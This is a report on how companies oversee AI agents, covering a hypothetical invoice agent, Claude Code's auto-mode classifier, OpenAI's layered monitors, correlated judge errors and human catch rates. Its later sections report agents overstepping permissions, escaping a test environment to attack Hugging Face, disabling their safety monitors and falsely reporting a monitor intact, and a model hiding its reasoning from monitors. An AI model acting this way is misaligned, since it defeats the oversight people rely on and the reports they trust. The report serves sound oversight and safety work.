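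An escalation route sets out who receives an unanswered request and when. If the clerk hasn't answered within four working hours, the request could go to his deputy, and by the end of the next day to the finance director. The Forum advises companies to match these deadlines to the speed of the agent. Two days may be fine for an invoice due in a month, as long as the payment waits, but is far too long for a suspected fault in an agent that keeps making a hundred payments an hour.

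The route should also cover disagreements. The company should decide in advance who has the final word if, for example, the finance director wants to restart the agent and the risk manager doesn't.

Stopping the agent takes more than a button. The Forum expects a company to be able to pause an agent, withdraw its access and return the work to its earlier state, and to test all this before launch. At the manufacturer, the procedure might run as follows:

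1. The clerk pauses new payments.
2. The security team cancels the agent's bank credentials, in case an attacker has them.
3. The clerk asks the bank to hold any payments it hasn't yet released.
4. The accounts department pays urgent invoices by hand.

The last step works only if someone still knows how to do it, so it is worth rehearsing. Any reviewer should be able to pause the agent without permission, but restarting it should require the finance director and the risk manager to agree on what went wrong.

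### Who does what

Most of this work falls to people who never look at an individual payment.

- The board decides what kinds of work the company will give to agents, and how much loss it is willing to risk.
- The business owner, here the finance director, defines the agent's job, proposes its limits and answers for the results.
- The risk function, which usually works with compliance and legal staff, assesses the proposal and sets the minimum level of review.
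- The security team issues the agent's credentials, builds protections against attack and tries to break them.
- The front-line reviewer approves or refuses single actions, can pause the agent, and reports anything that looks like a pattern.

Suppose the clerk notices that two suppliers have asked to change to the same bank account. He refuses both changes and pauses the agent. The security team withdraws the agent's credentials and investigates the emails, while the finance director contacts the suppliers and moves payments back to the clerks. She and the risk manager then decide whether the agent can restart, and with what limits. The board hears about the incident if the loss exceeds a threshold the board set in advance.

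The finance director benefits from a fast agent, since her department pays fewer late fees and may need fewer clerks. Someone without that interest should have to agree before she raises its limits. The Forum's method ensures this by requiring an "accountable risk owner" to sign as well as the business owner. In a small company one person may hold several roles, but these two are probably the most important to keep separate.

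PwC Singapore divides the work in much the same way for a system that drafts parts of internal reports. In IMDA's account, the owner is accountable for responsible use, a technology risk team advises on controls, the developers maintain the system, and staff must check and approve a draft before using it. The risk team has a supporting, advisory role there, but it should probably have a veto over an agent that moves money.

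### What the reviewer needs

Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of the professional services firm Marsh McLennan, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argue that a company should decide what a check is for before choosing who does it. A reviewer checking for accuracy needs to know the subject, while one checking for legal compliance needs to know the rules. Dinstein and Kim would have experienced customer service staff oversee a chatbot's refund decisions, but would check only periodically on a chatbot that helps people find forms. By the same reasoning, the accounts clerk should check for false invoices, but someone else should judge changes to the agent's permissions.

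The clerk needs to see the invoice, the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's payment history, preferably in one place. He also needs enough time to read them, so before the agent goes live, somebody has to compare the number of requests with the hours available.

Authority is harder to provide, because a company can grant it formally and still punish people for using it. Dan Leiva, founder of the advisory firm CXAmplify, says in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that reviewers must be able to stop a system "without penalty", or nobody will do it. The penalty can be mild. For example, if the clerk's bonus depends on paying invoices on time, each refusal costs him money. The manufacturer could leave disputed invoices out of that target, charge late fees to the agent's budget, and let managers overrule a refusal only in writing.

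IMDA suggests that companies can require a written justification before a reviewer either approves or rejects a high-risk action. That way, rejecting takes no more work than approving.

### Records and monthly reviews

The company should keep records that let an outsider reconstruct a decision. For any consequential event, the Forum wants the records to show which information and tools the agent used, which checkpoint applied, who approved the action and what happened next. The manufacturer can test this by asking an auditor to reconstruct one payment from three months ago without help. The auditor should be able to find the invoice, the agent's limits on that day, what the clerk saw on the screen, and how long he looked at it before approving the payment.

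It is better to start with the purchase order and the bank record, because the agent's own account of why it paid is weaker evidence. IMDA warns that the reasoning a model writes out may not faithfully explain what it did.

There is little research on how well such records work in practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how to build responsible-AI controls into working systems. Many proposed audit logs, records of where data came from, or approval gates, but fewer evaluated them under realistic conditions. The proposals also rarely connected what the software recorded with the people accountable for it. For example, an approval log might identify the approver only as "user 4471".

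Once a month, the finance director reviews the results as a whole. Besides repeated errors, she can look for unfairness between groups, which Gaube and colleagues give as an example of what to monitor across many decisions. The manufacturer might find that its agent delays invoices from small foreign suppliers far more often than others, although each delay looked reasonable by itself.

A company should also check how well its human reviewers are working. IMDA recommends tracking how often they reject or change what an agent proposes, and how quickly they respond. Few rejections and quick responses could mean either that the reviewer is careless or that the agent is accurate, so the Forum also suggests regular exercises using cases whose answers the company already knows.

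### One published method: the authorisation profile

The Forum's playbook combines most of these steps in a document called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, or ACAP. The World Economic Forum's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* (2026) describes it as a record of an agent's permissions in one particular setting. It has seven sections, which the manufacturer might fill in like this:

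| Section | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Pays suppliers' invoices, but doesn't add suppliers or negotiate prices; owned by the finance director |
| B. Operating context | Accounts inbox, purchase orders and bank; the countries and types of data involved |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and forbidden actions, with an approver for each conditional one |
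| D. Controls and enforcement | Payment cap at the bank, the agent's own login, stop procedure |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Test results, and the results required before any limit rises |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Wrong payments, near misses and every change to the agent |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Approval by the finance director and risk manager, and the date of the next review |

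The company first drafts sections A to E of the agent's profile. The business owner and risk owner must approve the draft before the agent moves towards release. Engineers then build the controls and test the agent in a copy of the real environment, where it can't move any money. After launch, the company keeps the profile up to date. If the agent gets a new tool or a higher limit, or causes a serious incident, the profile needs approval again.

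Each profile covers one use of an agent. If the sales department wants the same software to issue refunds, it has to write a second profile, because refunds go to different people and can go wrong in different ways. The Forum lets companies adjust the detail to the risk, so an experiment needs a less detailed profile than an agent that handles money.

The profile's main advantage is that a director, an engineer and an auditor can all work from the same document. The Forum developed it through workshops, meetings and interviews. Faster deployment and lower risk are listed as intended outcomes, but the Forum measured neither, so it is unknown whether the profile makes agents safer.

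It also leaves the clerk with the hardest part of the job, which is deciding whether to trust the agent in a particular case. Wang (2026), in *The missing layer of AI governance is the human one*, argues that frameworks like ACAP, which Wang helped to develop, define what an agent may do but don't settle that question. The clerk may know that he is the approver for a €6,000 invoice but not whether it is genuine.

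### Moving from "in" to "on" the loop

A company that starts with many approvals will soon want to remove some. Cognizant, an IT services company, requires people to sign off on the transactions its internal agents initiate, according to its chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat. He told TechTarget that the company is introducing more on-the-loop processes as its trust in the agents grows. In some of these processes, a second agent decides when a transaction needs a human.

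Human oversight of AI seems to have changed less than the talk about it suggests. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* reports on interviews with 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, mainly about the use of AI in software engineering. It places human oversight on a five-level scale, from none, through in the loop and on the loop, to a level where people only set goals, limits and rules for exceptions. On-the-loop oversight was still unusual, and no interviewee described an organisation at the highest level.

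The study proposes that problems arise when an agent's authority doesn't match the checks around it. An organisation takes risks it can't control if the agent has too much authority, and is more cautious than it needs to be if there are too many checks. One retail bank requires a human in the loop for every AI system, although its AI only assists people and takes no action by itself. The bank's engineering lead admitted that this slowed things down, but said the bank had accepted that deliberately to lower risk. At a national digital agency, about 94% of development staff used generative AI daily while the agency was still writing its policies. Eighteen interviews can't prove the hypothesis, and the researchers present it as something to test.

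An engineering consultant in the study described what happened when engineers gave an underwater vehicle more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. In a trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle. Its emergency stop worked, but repeating the tests should have made the stop unnecessary.

For the invoice agent, the equivalent mistake would be to raise the €2,000 limit because nothing had gone wrong lately. The Forum's "promotion gates" require the company to decide in advance what evidence would justify a higher limit. The clerk's past approvals can serve as evidence of the agent's accuracy only if he checked the payments. He could have approved 500 of them without reading them, so someone else should recheck a random sample.

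If a check of 500 random payments finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, because the usual 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number checked. If the agent makes 10,000 such payments a year, up to 60 of them could be wrong. The finance director might accept that rate for payments of €3,000, but she would be unwise to accept it for changes of bank details.

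### How many companies have done this?

Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries for *The State of AI in the Enterprise* in August and September 2025, half of them in IT and half in other parts of the business. Twenty-three percent said their companies were using AI agents at least moderately, and 74% expected to be doing so within two years. Only 21% reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

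TechTarget and others have reported the 74% as the share of companies that plan to deploy agents. The question was about how much companies expected to use agents, so the share that plans some deployment is probably higher.

The 21% and the 23% may describe different companies, since some may have written policies for agents they hardly use, so the two figures don't show that nearly every company using agents governs them well. Respondents also judged their own companies' maturity, and a director who has approved a policy may call it mature before anyone has tested the stop procedure. On a broader question, 30% considered their companies highly prepared on risk and governance for adopting AI.

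Deloitte, which ran the survey through its own AI Institute, sells advice on AI agents, so it benefits if executives worry about a governance gap. The survey targeted organisations at the leading edge of AI, so ordinary companies may be further behind. The answers are more than a year old, and the share of organisations with mature governance may have changed.

The 2026 interview study is useful mainly as evidence of how organisations differ. It can't show what percentage have working oversight, because its researchers chose participants for variety and partly through their own professional networks. The researchers, from universities in Sweden, Italy and the United States, also have consulting and research ties in some of the same industries, though none interviewed anyone about a project they were consulting on at the time.

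## How does automated oversight work, and what does it leave to people?

The manufacturer's invoice agent already runs under two automated checks. The bank refuses any payment above €10,000, and a program compares each smaller payment with the purchase order. Both apply rules that a person wrote in advance. Other automated checks use an AI model to judge cases that no fixed rule covers, and some only examine the record after the agent has acted.

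### Four kinds of automated check

Fixed rules and permission lists are the simplest kind of automated oversight. A rule allows an action, forbids it or sends it to a person. It gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run, but it covers only the cases its author thought of. A program that compares invoices with delivery records will pass an invoice for goods that arrived broken, because the record shows only that they arrived.

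A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. Here, it labels each action "allow" or "block" before the agent carries it out. Modern classifiers are often language models themselves, so they can assess actions that nobody put on a list. But they block some harmless actions and allow some harmful ones.

Other AI models grade outputs instead of actions. Such a model, called a large language model (LLM) judge, scores a report or a reply to a customer against written criteria, or picks the better of two versions. AI developers also use judges' choices to train new models, so a judge's mistake can carry over into those models.

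Monitors read logs, which record what an agent did and sometimes the reasoning it wrote out. A monitor can check a whole sequence of steps, such as ten small payments that look harmless one at a time. It usually runs too late to stop the first payment but may still stop the rest.

### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It can edit files, run commands and use the network on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for approval before most of these actions. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow them instead of the user.

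Auto mode started in March 2026 as a research preview for one type of subscription (The Decoder, *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*). In August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's current documentation lists it as the default for interactive sessions on every plan in recent versions of the software. A company may therefore have moved its programmers from in the loop to, at most, on the loop by installing an update, without ever discussing the change.

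Suppose one of the manufacturer's programmers asks Claude Code to fix a fault in the invoice software. Each action the agent proposes goes through the same sequence, and the first step that applies decides the outcome:

1. **Permission rules.** The company or the programmer may have listed actions to allow, forbid or always ask about. A match usually settles the matter, although a few sensitive actions need a further check even if a rule allows them.
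2. **Low-risk actions.** The agent can generally read files, and edit those in the project folder, without asking anyone. Programmers can review and undo such edits later.
3. **The classifier.** Nearly everything else goes here, including most commands that change something and most contact with outside systems.
4. **After a block.** The agent receives the reason, then usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the programmer for permission.

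Some users write broad permission rules to avoid interruptions, such as one that allows any command. Claude Code suspends these rules in auto mode, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the case at length in the second stage. When Anthropic tried this on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also lets through a few more of the dangerous actions.

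Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It withholds the agent's own explanations, which might lead the classifier to allow something it shouldn't, and the contents of files and web pages, where someone could have planted instructions. A separate program scans those contents and warns the agent if they look like an attempt to take control of it.

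Because of these limits, if a programmer says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job with a particular number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

The classifier's hardest task is to work out what the user has agreed to. Anthropic's guide for administrators gives the example of a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a software project. An instruction to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise one, but "force-push this branch" does. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but treated an earlier remark as consent to more than the user meant. A user who read the approval request wouldn't make that mistake about their own instructions.

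Auto mode is most useful when an agent pursues a legitimate task by means that nobody approved. Anthropic describes two such cases, both blocked by the classifier. In one, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the other, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control.

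### When control returns to a person

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user to decide. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Companies can't change either limit. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems, but they may also mean the agent is trying to do something it shouldn't.

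This fallback requires a person who is available to respond. If an unattended agent has no way to ask for approval, the action stays blocked and the agent continues with its other work. Claude Code also refuses an action if the classifier fails to return a verdict. That matches IMDA's advice to refuse by default when supervisors are unreachable, though a programmer who leaves the agent running overnight may find much of the job unfinished.

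An agent can also hand part of its work to a second agent. The classifier checks the assignment before the second agent starts, then each action the second agent takes, and then its final report. The check on the assignment matters because the second agent gets its instructions from the first agent, and a classifier that looked only at those instructions could mistake them for the user's.

### Hard denials and administrator settings

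The classifier applies its rules in a fixed order of strength:

- A hard denial blocks an action whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending data such as code or passwords to outsiders.
- A soft denial blocks an action that is destructive or risky but sometimes necessary.
- An exception, written in advance, can lift a soft denial but not a hard one.
- A specific instruction from the user can also lift a soft denial.

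Administrators write these rules in ordinary sentences, and the classifier interprets them. Employees can add their own exceptions, which may override a soft denial set by the company. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule in the company's centrally controlled settings. Claude Code applies that rule before the classifier runs, and employees can't override it.

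Administrators can also name actions that always need a person's approval, even in auto mode, or turn auto mode off. The first option lets the manufacturer require approval for changes to its payment software while the classifier handles the rest. These approval rules may match only commands written in the expected form, so an important rule needs a check that inspects the whole command.

A programmer can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to release anything until he has looked at it. The classifier then blocks a release. A written rule is safer, though, because the classifier rereads the conversation each time, and in a long session the software may shorten the record and drop that message.

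Much of the administrators' work is giving the classifier information about the company. By default, it treats only the current project and the online copies already linked to it as safe. Administrators have to list the company's other storage, its internal websites and the places where it keeps sensitive data, and update the list when the systems change. If the manufacturer gives up a storage account but leaves it on the trusted list, the classifier will keep treating it as safe.

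Several decisions stay with people by default. The classifier blocks the agent from releasing software to live systems, merging code changes that no human has approved, and altering its own permissions. Users can authorise some of these actions, but they have to do so specifically.

In Anthropic's tests, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers who approved requests by hand. The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on. Anthropic had earlier written that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. Outside testers from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that auto mode's classifier missed, and it still missed some after Anthropic strengthened it.

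### Monitors that read the record

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs one of the most elaborate log-reading systems that any company has described. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), its purpose is to detect unauthorised behaviour early enough for people to intervene. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a report in Spanish, set out its four layers:

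| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Probes | Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity and accept many false alarms |
| AI reviewer | A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools |
| Investigating agent | A second agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence |
| Automated investigation | For sensitive work, software compares the agent's record with network logs before it decides whether to alert a person |

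Checks that use few resources cover a great deal of activity, and those that use more cover only what the earlier layers pass on. Some of the most sensitive work skips the probes and goes straight to the AI reviewer.

OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect new kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they didn't flag. The clerk's weekly sample of small payments can serve the same purpose for the manufacturer, as long as he picks it at random. If he looked only at flagged payments, the company would miss the errors its software doesn't recognise.

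Diario TI reports that in September 2026, monitoring software detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, and OpenAI, rather than the software, decided to pause training of its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation.

Monitoring also works only if it is switched on. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The monitors for this kind of behaviour weren't active during those tests. OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour and found that its current monitors would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face.

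An agent can also interfere with monitoring. On 20 October OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of the company's internal monitoring during coding tasks earlier that month. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then wrongly told the programmer that it had left its monitor in place. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

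OpenAI didn't count the two incidents among its most severe. It said it had no satisfying explanation yet, and it is testing whether its models are overzealous in following instructions or tend to avoid being watched. In either case, a company that uses agents shouldn't let them change the software that checks them, and someone should confirm from a separate source that the checks are running rather than rely on the agents' reports.

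Monitors that read an agent's reasoning are also less effective when the model leaves out its intention to cheat, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. In separate alignment tests, Astra was better than its predecessor at respecting security limits, so a model can behave better and still be harder to monitor.

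### Do two models make the same mistakes?

Auto mode uses one Claude model to check another. Many companies have similar arrangements, or combine votes from several models, assuming that one will detect what another misses. This works well only if the models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested that assumption on existing records of models answering multiple-choice questions. One set covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another set, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

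Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might expect. With other factors held constant, sharing a maker raised agreement on wrong answers by only about two to seven percentage points. The more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes coincided. Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade the others. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because a grader accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

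Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, worked out how much a vote among AI judges is worth. Ten judges chose the better of two responses in 1,133 cases where the researchers already had a trusted answer. The researchers measured how strongly the judges' errors went together, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The average for a pair of judges was 0.206. A standard formula turns this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

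*equivalent number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. For ten judges, that gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, so even a unanimous vote of ten provided only as much evidence as three or four independent opinions.

The ten judges were fairly small models. Hossain and colleagues also tested three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each chose correctly in 91% to 93% of cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, so using three models instead of one improved accuracy very little.

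Suppose the manufacturer uses two AI checks that each miss 10% of false invoices. If their errors were independent, both checks would miss 1% of them. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, both would miss about 6%. The second check is still worth having, but if the finance director multiplied the two rates and reported 1% to the board, she would understate the miss rate about sixfold.

Adding weaker models made opinions more varied but did not necessarily improve decisions. Together, six leading models and five small ones were equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but their majority was right in 91.5% of cases, slightly less often than the three leading models alone.

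A different type of checker may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of automated grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study covered only two decision models, and some apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human graders who supplied the correct answers.

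None of these experiments tested classifiers that block an agent's actions, so the figures may not apply to auto mode. A classifier that doesn't see the agent's explanations should be harder to persuade, but it would still have any blind spot that both models acquired in training. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find such blind spots. In a company, those answers have to come from people who know the work, such as a clerk who can tell which of 200 old invoices were false.

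### Human and automated checks compared

The table assumes a reviewer who has the time and information to do the job properly, which many don't.

| | Human reviewer | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | From seconds to days, depending on who is available | Usually fast enough to check an action before it runs; log monitors may take minutes |
| Coverage | A sample, or the riskiest cases, once volumes grow | Every action that passes through it, and none that doesn't |
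| Consistency over time | Tends to decline over a long run of requests | Doesn't tire, but a new model or rule can change its results |
| Knowledge of context and purpose | Can know the business and ask colleagues | Limited to the rules and information it receives |
| Unfamiliar cases | Can stop and investigate, if something seems wrong | A fixed rule may not apply at all; an AI model may judge wrongly |
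| Errors shared with the system it checks | Less likely if the reviewer looks at the original evidence, more likely if he relies on the agent's summary | Likely when both are language models |
| Accountability | A named person can explain the decision and answer for it | None; people answer for choosing and maintaining it |

Software has a clear advantage in the first three rows, which matter most for frequent, small and reversible actions. The manufacturer's agent may make hundreds of payments a day, and no clerk could check each one with the same attention all day.

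People have an advantage over automated oversight when the facts needed for a check are outside the system. For example, an employee can phone a supplier to confirm its new bank details. Having a second or third AI model read only the supplier's email adds almost nothing to the check.

A company can't assign the last row to software. If a classifier allows a payment to a fraudster, the finance director has to explain to the board why she relied on it, what tests she had seen, and who was supposed to respond when it raised an alarm.

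## How many AI errors do human reviewers catch, compared with automated checks?

A company can't calculate its reviewers' catch rate (the share of harmful or wrong outputs they stop) from its own records, because those records don't include errors that nobody noticed. To measure the rate, someone has to plant a known number of errors and count how many the reviewers reject. In 2026, Anthropic did this with 1,053 people who approved Claude Code's requests by hand, and compared their results with those of auto mode's classifier.

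### One dangerous command for each tester

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did not run that command.

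Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. With this many testers, chance could move the human figure by only about two percentage points either way, so it can't explain the gap.

People also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate stayed the same regardless of session length.

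The set-up may have made people look worse at reviewing than they are. Testers had nothing of their own to lose and didn't know the project, whereas a programmer at the manufacturer might recognise a folder as the only copy of last year's invoices and refuse to delete it. On the other hand, people are probably more careful than usual when they know they are being evaluated.

Higher stakes might not help as much as expected. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian news report, describes a July 2026 study in which Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro gave 3,132 people hard questions along with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong. Participants could always answer that they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what people achieved without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalizing wrong ones weakened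 the effect only slightly. But answering quiz questions differs from approving a command that could destroy your own work, so higher stakes may still help more in that case.

A catch rate also means little without the number of false alarms, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch 100% of errors. Anthropic counted only catches in its experiment, but in its earlier trial on employees' sessions, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which suggests it didn't reach its 89% catch rate by blocking nearly everything.

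The 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands. In a separate test, the classifier missed 12% of Apollo Research's attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The software developer Simon Willison, who wrote about the results in August 2026, accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

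### Adding a person after the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone stopped 937 commands, a catch rate of 89.0%. If a person had also approved or refused every action after the classifier, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

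The gain is small partly because the testers missed so much, and partly because they did worst on the commands the classifier allowed, where they were needed most. They refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, not six. Hossain and colleagues found that two AI judges often make the same mistake, and to some extent the same seems to be true of a classifier and a person in a hurry. But six is a small number, and Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, so the true overlap could be somewhat larger or smaller.

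The two checks could also interfere with each other. Testers in the experiment worked without a classifier, but someone who knows that software has already approved a command may look at it even less carefully. In that case, the real gain would be below 0.6 percentage points.

### A reviewer who sees only a few cases

Anthropic tested people who had to approve one request after another, most of them harmless. Many companies use reviewers differently. The manufacturer's clerk sees only payments above €2,000 and has the purchase order and delivery record in front of him. His catch rate could be far higher than 13.6%, but we can't tell from the experiment how much higher.

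There are several reasons to expect a clerk who checks payments to perform differently from a tester. A clerk with six payments to check in a day has time for each one. If something has already marked a payment as unusual, he knows it may contain a fault. Gaube and colleagues add that error detection depends on how easy the error is to detect, whether the overseer can identify it, and how well the available interventions work. A clerk can phone the supplier, while a tester who saw a line of code and two buttons had little information to use.

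Sending reviewers fewer requests may not be enough. Testers approved about five out of every six dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had answered few prompts. Reviewers probably also need better information about the selected cases and a clear reason to look closely at them.

Who selects the cases also matters. If reviewers see only the commands the classifier flags as suspicious, they never see the 116 it labeled safe. A company can avoid this by reserving whole categories for people, such as every change of bank details, however the classifier rates them. As a hypothetical example, if such a rule had sent half of the 116 missed commands to reviewers who caught half of those, the total would have risen by 29 commands, to about 91.7%. A person who reviews a few well-chosen cases could thus add more than one who reviews everything.

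Anthropic's data on ordinary use gives some support to this idea. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The contrast suggests that people engage more with a plan, where they can see what the agent intends to do, than with a single command. Most prompts are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

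Some experienced users seem to have moved on their own from approving each action (in the loop) to supervising the agent and stepping in selectively (on the loop). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions from before auto mode existed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5% for newer users.

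Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. People should be most useful in these cases because they know something the agent doesn't. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody measured how many interruptions prevented harm, or how much harm these users failed to stop.

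The same study found that people don't yet concentrate on the difficult cases. Among Anthropic's business and developer customers, humans had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic says this is because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. But only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, a company whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would have about 80 irreversible ones for people to check. All of these percentages are estimates, because Claude classified the tool calls and Anthropic couldn't see reviews that its customers carried out later.

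### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions to see whether manual approval leads to more damage in practice, which an experiment with planted commands can't show. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

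Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at or above that level that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions had a higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because flagged sessions aren't a random sample. If 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions were flagged, and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, the same percentages would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions. Auto mode would look safer among flagged sessions even though serious harm was slightly more common in it overall. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers needed to rule it out.

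Users at the time also chose whether to turn on auto mode. Those who did may have been more experienced, which would make auto mode look better than it is, or may have given the agent longer and riskier tasks, which would make it look worse. Random assignment would have removed this problem. Anthropic avoided it in the experiment by comparing both checks on the same commands.

People also don't review every command in a "manual" session. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that ran without anyone seeing a prompt. If so, the comparison is better evidence of how people use manual approval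 than of how well it works when they read each request.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains when customers let it work for longer, so it had an interest in this result. The gap is too large to dismiss the experiment for that reason, but another company or a university should repeat it. Willison wanted independent confirmation of a related finding, that in one test auto mode stopped every attempt to hijack the agent with hidden instructions.

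### Do people and AI do better together?

Programmers who approve commands are a narrow group, but researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people who work with AI in other fields. Most of these experiments measured the quality of the final decisions, which is a broader measure than a catch rate because it also falls when a reviewer overrules a correct answer.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much like a human in the loop.

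To compare such different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. A value of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). On average, the best result would have come from using only the stronger of the two.

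The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

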